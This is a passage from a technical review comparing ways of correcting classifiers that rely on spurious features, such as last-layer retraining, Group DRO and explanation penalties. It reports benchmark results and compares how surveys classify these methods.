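DFR starts from an observation about networks that rely on a confound. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on birds cut out and placed on plain grey.

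| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background could recognise birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned the right features, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

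DFR therefore replaces only the last layer. It trains the new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, so that the background does not predict the type of bird. Only this small set needs group labels, whereas Group DRO needs them for every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data and compared the two methods' worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, two of images and two of text.

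| Benchmark | Confound | No correction | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, inference | Negation words | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, toxicity | Identity terms | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

DFR can't help if the network never learned the right features. This happened in an experiment where each image had a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit matched the class perfectly. The digit was so much easier to learn than the vehicle that a new last layer could not recover good information about the vehicle.

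### What each method needs

Unlike masks, group labels don't show where the confound is. The more important difference is whether the method needs images that break the confound.

| Method | Annotation for training | Images that break the confound |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | Masks for some training images | Not needed |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training images | Needed in the training set |
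| DFR | Group labels for a small set | Needed in that set |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Group labels for a sample | At least one class with and without the confound |
| CFKD | Judgements on generated image pairs | Not needed |

Heo and colleagues suggest using masks where such images are hard to get, as in medical imaging. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports results on Waterbirds with a perfect confound, where no such images are available. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 43.2% for no correction. A penalty based on concepts identified as confounds reached 57.9%, though the same penalty with unrelated concepts also reached 46.6%.

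Boxes gave a similar result on Waterbirds-100. Rao and colleagues note that their correction is "soft", and that some corrected networks still classified images by the wrong feature.

Explanations clearly have the advantage when no training image breaks the confound. But in standard Waterbirds only 240 of the 4,795 training images break it, and Group DRO still reached 91.4%. Someone who can collect a few hundred such images may therefore gain much more from them than from masks.

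### A test with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested the range between these cases, where images that break the confound exist but are very rare. Their 2026 study compared Group DRO and DFR with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on five datasets:

- Squares: the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the confound is background brightness.
- CelebA Smiling: the confound is the strength of an added watermark.
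- CelebA Blond: the confound is gender.
- Camelyon17: the task is to find cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, and the confound is the colour of the stain.
- Follicles: the confound is the size of the follicle.

The first four datasets had 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric versions, the confound matched the label in 98% of images of both classes, which left two rare groups with 8 training images and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric versions, only one class was confounded, so there was one rare group. Follicles had 1,507 images and a milder natural imbalance, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

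For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 from scratch and applied every method to that same network. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network got 97.5% of the validation images right, but its average accuracy over the four groups in the test set was 51.1%. The table gives average-group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent, when the methods had correct group labels. The last row averages the results above it.

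| Dataset | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
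| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
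| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the best average-group accuracy in six of the nine tests, and RR-ClArC beat Group DRO in eight. P-ClArC's lead over Group DRO is less clear, because the two are about equal on worst-group accuracy.

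Asymmetric Camelyon17 is the main exception. DFR had the best average there, and Group DRO had by far the best worst-group accuracy. CFKD left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender examined the generated tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong, since judging such images takes expert knowledge.

Besides the small number of images, other conditions put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that DFR works much better with images the network has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, usually 32, so that DFR would not get extra data. In most cases, the network already classified all of these correctly, so the loss was almost zero and retraining changed little. They also applied Group DRO to networks that had already been trained, which leads to the same problem Sagawa and colleagues had found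 with memorised images.

CFKD's teacher was an oracle trained on data with equal groups. A human expert could probably judge smiles or hair colour just as well, but the other methods did not have the oracle's help. Bender is also one of CFKD's creators.

On Follicles, where the smallest group was larger, DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD and had the best worst-group accuracy. This fits the explanation that scarce data had limited DFR's accuracy. With only one network per dataset and no error bars, differences as small as 1.2 points could be due to chance.

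### When the group labels contain errors

Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. They could use only five of the nine datasets because SpRAy's labels for the other four were too poor. The table shows average-group accuracy (%), first with correct labels and then with SpRAy's.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
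| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

RR-ClArC now beat Group DRO only on the two versions of Squares, and it did worse than no correction on Follicles. CFKD uses no group labels, so its results stayed the same.

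The main problem for RR-ClArC was choosing among its many settings. When a rare group has two validation images, one wrong label can change which network looks best. On the smiling faces, one of the 20 networks with the highest validation scores would have done about as well as the network chosen with correct labels, but a worse one scored highest. Group DRO and DFR have far fewer settings, so they are less exposed to this problem.

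The study did not test RRR or any other penalty that uses pixel masks. The closest method it tested was RR-ClArC. Those results suggest that a gradient penalty can beat Group DRO when the annotation is accurate and counterexamples are scarce, but they are weak evidence about penalties on pixels.

### Masks compared with group labels

Heo and colleagues compared mask penalties with Group DRO on three datasets. RRR had higher worst-class accuracy on the digits with a coloured panel (46.2% against 28.1%) and on the leaves (68.2% against 58.0%). But the groups in both datasets were just the classes, so they would give Group DRO no information about the confound.

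Only the groups for the ISIC skin photographs also recorded whether there was a coloured patch:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.3% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 66.6% | 58.5% |
| RRR | 76.4% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 73.4% | 60.9% |
| PGD-Ex and RRR | 79.6% | 67.5% |

RRR and CDEP were barely better than Group DRO on the worst group, though they lost less average accuracy. Part of their gain also came from doing better on one group and worse on another. RRR raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. RRR beat Group DRO more clearly when combined with training against the worst change inside the mask. Heo and colleagues call the comparison unfair to Group DRO because masks contain more information than group labels.

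The evidence on Waterbirds is less direct. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, trained with an RRR penalty but replaced human masks with Grad-CAM maps from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The maps estimated how relevant each region was to a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", and the penalty was larger for less relevant regions. They report a 15% improvement in worst-group accuracy when the background matched the bird perfectly. However, they compared their method only with others that use no labels for the confound, so we can't tell how it would rank against Group DRO or DFR.

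Comparing figures from separate studies is risky because the same method's score varies between them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 90.6% in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and 89.9% in *SAGE* (2026). It is only 78.6% in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025). Their own method, which also uses group labels, scored 91.2%, almost 13 points above their figure for Group DRO but slightly below the 91.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues list for Group DRO.

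A network can also give good explanations without being robust. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a model that explains its answers through concepts found in separate image segments. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.0%, the best of the concept-based models compared, but Group DRO reached 86.0% and DFR 92.9%.

### Does pretraining reduce the need for correction?

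Pretraining on a large image collection can leave less to correct, as with the vision transformer that Dembinsky and colleagues tested, but pretraining alone doesn't remove a confound. Kirichenko and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet for all their Waterbirds experiments, yet without correction, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the confound was perfect. Pretraining can supply features good enough that training a new last layer is sufficient. This may be another reason why DFR did poorly in Delzer and Bender's study, where the networks started from random weights. However, Kirichenko and colleagues recovered good features from some networks that hadn't been pretrained.

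Some biases also lie in earlier layers, which last-layer retraining (DFR) does not change. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and the one that Kirichenko and colleagues tested classified by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with DFR and to 60.3% with whole-network training.

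Masks and last-layer retraining can also work together. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which made the network rely less on backgrounds. When they included some of the original photographs in the retraining, accuracy on the originals fell only slightly. Pasting an object onto a new background requires its outline, so an annotator's masks could supply the balanced data that DFR needs even when every original image contains the confound.

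## What do the surveys agree on, and what do they leave out?

Few experiments compare mask penalties with Group DRO, partly because the two methods come from separate literatures with different vocabularies. Several surveys have tried to bring this work together, but they use different names for it and classify the same methods differently.

### Names for the same idea

The broadest name is explanation-guided learning. Gupta and Narayanan use it for any training that relies on explanations to improve a model, and write the objective with three terms:

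$$
\min_f\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(X),\,Y\big) \;+\; \alpha\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(g(f,X,Y),\,\hat M\big) \;+\; \beta\,\Omega\big(g(f,X,Y)\big)
$$

Here g is the explanation of the model f, and M̂ is the explanation a person says is right. The first two terms match the general form Rieger and colleagues gave for RRR. The third term, Ω, needs no annotation and expresses a general preference about explanations, for example that only a few inputs should matter.

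Most of the other names refer to part of this objective or to one way of using it:

- Explanatory supervision is the second term, which compares the model's explanation with a human one.
- An attribution prior is an expectation about attributions that the loss enforces. It can come from a person, like the list of identity terms that Liu and Avci used, or it can be a general rule, such as that neighbouring pixels should have similar scores.
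- Model guidance, the name that Ghitu and colleagues use, means steering a model through its attributions. It doesn't imply that a person reacts to the model's explanations during training.
- Explanatory interactive learning is the loop in which a person does react to them. It includes CAIPI, which has no explanation loss at all.

Names for the fault vary too. Steinmann and colleagues define the main terms in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. They advise against calling the misleading feature a confounder, because in causal inference the word means a common cause. In Waterbirds, a bird's traits determine both its class and where it lives, so the traits are the confounder and the background is the shortcut feature.

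They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds live near water, but a photographer's tag may appear in one class's images only because of where someone found them. A more representative sample would remove the correlation with the tag but not the one with water.

### What each survey covers

In the earliest survey here, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) covered work in which people see a text model's explanations and give feedback that fixes the model. They started from a few central papers and followed the citations in both directions. They also ran 16 keyword searches, took the top 100 results of each, and kept the 234 papers that appeared in at least two. After checking these by hand, they selected 15.

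They describe each paper by its context (the task, the model and the source of the fault), its workflow and its experimental setting. In the workflow, feedback can update a model by adjusting its parameters directly, by changing the training data or by influencing the training process, as an explanation loss does. They don't cite RRR, although Ross and colleagues had tried a variant of it on newsgroup posts. They mainly complain that nobody had tested which kind of update suits which task or model.

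*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) covers images and tables as well as text. It is a conceptual guide, not an exhaustive review, and sorts methods by their goal, the kind of explanation, the kind of feedback and how the model incorporates that feedback. It classifies RRR as a method for debugging a model. RRR explains single predictions by scoring the inputs, lets the user correct the scores, and adds a term to the loss. Ten of the 22 entries in the survey's table of methods add such a term.

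Teso and colleagues judge the field against eight principles that Kulesza and colleagues proposed for interactive debugging, and conclude that no general method satisfies all of them. The principles include giving faithful explanations, making changes easy to reverse, and always acting on feedback. RRR conflicts with the principle of always acting on feedback, because the prediction loss can override a mask. Teso and colleagues warn that people may stop giving feedback if the system ignores it.

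*Beyond explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) has a broader scope, covering any use of explanations to improve a model, whether or not a person corrects anything. It classifies methods by the part of training that the explanation changes, such as the data, the intermediate features or the loss, and RRR belongs under the loss. Weber and colleagues conclude that the benefits can be significant, but that success depends on the model, the dataset and the explanation method. *IMPACTX* (2025) lists performance, convergence, robustness and efficiency among the properties that such methods try to improve.

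*Going Beyond XAI*, by Gao and colleagues, is a survey of explanation-guided learning. According to Gupta and Narayanan, it sorts methods by the type of explanation they use and covers many that explain single predictions.

Gupta and Narayanan's survey covers only visual concepts and sorts methods by whether they aim to improve interpretability or generalisation. They add that using explanations to improve generalisation automatically makes a model more interpretable. The 2026 experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues are evidence against this, because training on the object alone improved accuracy while the attribution maps often became less faithful. Two acronyms in the survey's tables are also easy to misread. "RRR" refers to *Right for the Right Concept*, and "HINT" refers to a method for linking neurons to concepts, not to the ranking loss by Selvaraju and colleagues.

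Steinmann and colleagues' survey has the broadest scope. They separate detecting shortcuts from mitigating them, and group mitigation methods by whether they act on the dataset, the model or the model's use after training. They place RRR among the model-level methods, in a group called explanation regularisation. This group accounts for six of the 68 entries in their table of mitigation methods, which also includes Group DRO and last-layer retraining. They conclude that researchers have often developed similar methods in isolation under different names, and so rarely compare them. Their own survey is an example, since its seven-entry list of earlier surveys omits those by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, Teso and colleagues, and Weber and colleagues.

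### Where the schemes divide the methods

The table places five methods in each scheme and in the typology by Friedrich and colleagues. Italics mark placements inferred from a survey's categories.

| Survey | RRR | HINT | CAIPI | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni | *Training process* | *Training process* | Training data | *Training process* | *Training data* |
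| Teso and colleagues | Input scores, added loss | Input scores, added loss | Input scores, new data | *Concepts, added loss* | *No clear type, new data* |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Penalty | Reward | New data | *Penalty* | *New data* |
| Weber and colleagues | *Loss* | *Loss* | *Data* | *Loss* | *Data* |
| Gupta and Narayanan | *Generalisation* | *Generalisation* | Generalisation | *Generalisation* | *Generalisation* |
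| Steinmann and colleagues | Model, explanation regularisation | *Model, explanation regularisation* | Dataset, augmentation | Model, explanation regularisation | *Dataset, augmentation* |

Five of the six schemes separate methods that change the loss from methods that change the data. The distinction matters in practice because methods that change the loss usually need a differentiable model, while CAIPI, which changes the data, doesn't.

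Only Friedrich and colleagues separate RRR, which penalises wrong explanations, from HINT, which rewards right ones and so can leave the model using the confound. Only Teso and colleagues separate RRR from RR-ClArC, by distinguishing explanations based on inputs from those based on concepts. Their example is an attribution map that highlights a red sports car. The map doesn't show whether the model relied on the object being a car, a sports car or red, so a person can't tell what to correct.

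CFKD is the hardest method to classify. Its explanation is a generated image rather than an input score, a training example, a rule or a concept. It also helps a person discover the confound, so it belongs under both detection and mitigation in Steinmann and colleagues' scheme. It dates from 2023, but their tables of methods don't include it.

Steinmann and colleagues class the original ClArC method, which shifts activations, as data augmentation, but they group its variant RR-ClArC with RRR. In Weber and colleagues' scheme, the original method would probably count as a change to intermediate features.

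The table's categories don't show whether a method needs examples that break the link between the confound and the label. Steinmann and colleagues make this distinction when they sort datasets. They call a shortcut perfect if it occurs in every example of one class and in no other class, semi-perfect if it occurs in only one class but not in every example, and soft if the link is looser. They note that Group DRO cannot correct a model that relies on a decoy present in all samples, while explanatory interactive learning would handle this case particularly easily. Sorting the methods by the same three levels would help users choose a method more than sorting them by the stage of training they change.

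### Where the surveys agree

The surveys agree most clearly that no method is best in every setting. Friedrich and colleagues proposed this as a "no free lunch" hypothesis and tested it on six methods. Teso and colleagues repeat their conclusion, and Weber and colleagues reached a similar view from their own experiments on toy and realistic problems.

The surveys also agree that the field lacks fair comparisons. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni wrote in 2021 that most papers only compared a model before and after debugging, or compared versions of one method. Friedrich and colleagues' comparison partly addressed this a year later. But in 2024 Steinmann and colleagues found that studies used the same few datasets but made different assumptions about the annotations and the strength of the confound, which makes their results hard to compare.

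This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the surveys' authors often helped create the methods they review. Teso co-developed CAIPI. Stammer co-wrote both the overview by Teso and colleagues and the typology by Friedrich and colleagues. Weber, Lapuschkin and Samek, who wrote *Beyond explaining* with one other author, also worked on ClArC. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni co-wrote two of the 15 papers they selected. The surveys' shared criticisms are more convincing because they apply to the authors' own work, but their shared optimism about explanations deserves more caution.

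The surveys disagree more about the role of people. For Teso and colleagues, interaction solves the problem of where the masks come from, which RRR and HINT leave open. Most datasets don't have masks, and a person in the loop only needs to correct the faults that the model shows. Steinmann and colleagues accept that a person may have to decide what counts as a shortcut, but want to limit this work because users are often reluctant to check many examples.

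### Real annotators

Experiments on text involve real people more often than the image experiments on RRR do. Of the 15 papers that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni selected, ten collected feedback from people, four simulated it and one did not report how it was obtained. In one of those ten papers, Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers LIME explanations for ten predictions by a text classifier and asked which words should not have mattered. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds.

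Other studies in the survey show what simulated masks leave out. Ghai and colleagues found that people comment on the few features that most surprise them and ignore the rest, which suggests that real masks will often be incomplete. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests, counterexamples lost most of their benefit when masks were incomplete. Ghai and colleagues also found that people without training are bad at judging how much to change an importance score. This favours binary masks, which only require people to mark where the model is wrong.

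Correcting a model can also change how much people trust it, but the evidence conflicts. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations of a poor model reduced trust and that letting people give feedback restored some of it. Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving feedback reduced trust even when the model improved. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore think it is safer to get feedback from developers or experts on the team than from end users, except on faults that only end users can identify. They also recommend combining feedback from several people.

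Wu and colleagues showed in 2019 that the correction loop can also make a model worse, even when each correction improves one prediction. An experiment that supplies every mask at the start can't detect this problem.

### Annotation cost and large models

Correcting a model takes computation to produce the explanations, people's time to read and respond to them, and further computation to retrain the model. None of the 15 text papers considered all three together. A few measured the human effort, for example by giving people the same amount of time either to correct explanations or to label examples. Friedrich and colleagues counted how many corrections each method needed, but not how long people would take to give them.

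The faults in these experiments were also often unrealistically easy to fix. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a criticism by Lakkaraju and colleagues that simple preprocessing, such as deleting punctuation or names, would have removed many of them. If so, the easiest way to correct those faults doesn't require explanations.

There is little evidence on large models. Only two of the 15 text papers used pretrained language models (BERT and RoBERTa), and all 15 used only English data. Of the 29 datasets that Steinmann and colleagues list for studying shortcuts, 26 are for classification. They warn that methods which act on the dataset or on training don't transfer directly to large pretrained models. Their table has only three methods that work after training, and two of these are for language models. One adapts the prompt and the other retrieves extra text to steer the answer, but neither penalises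 an attribution map.

The surveys also consider it an open question how to correct a model pretrained on general data and then fine-tuned on a small dataset, which is now a common way to build a classifier. Some studies suggest that pretraining makes a model more robust, while others suggest that fine-tuning can undo this benefit.
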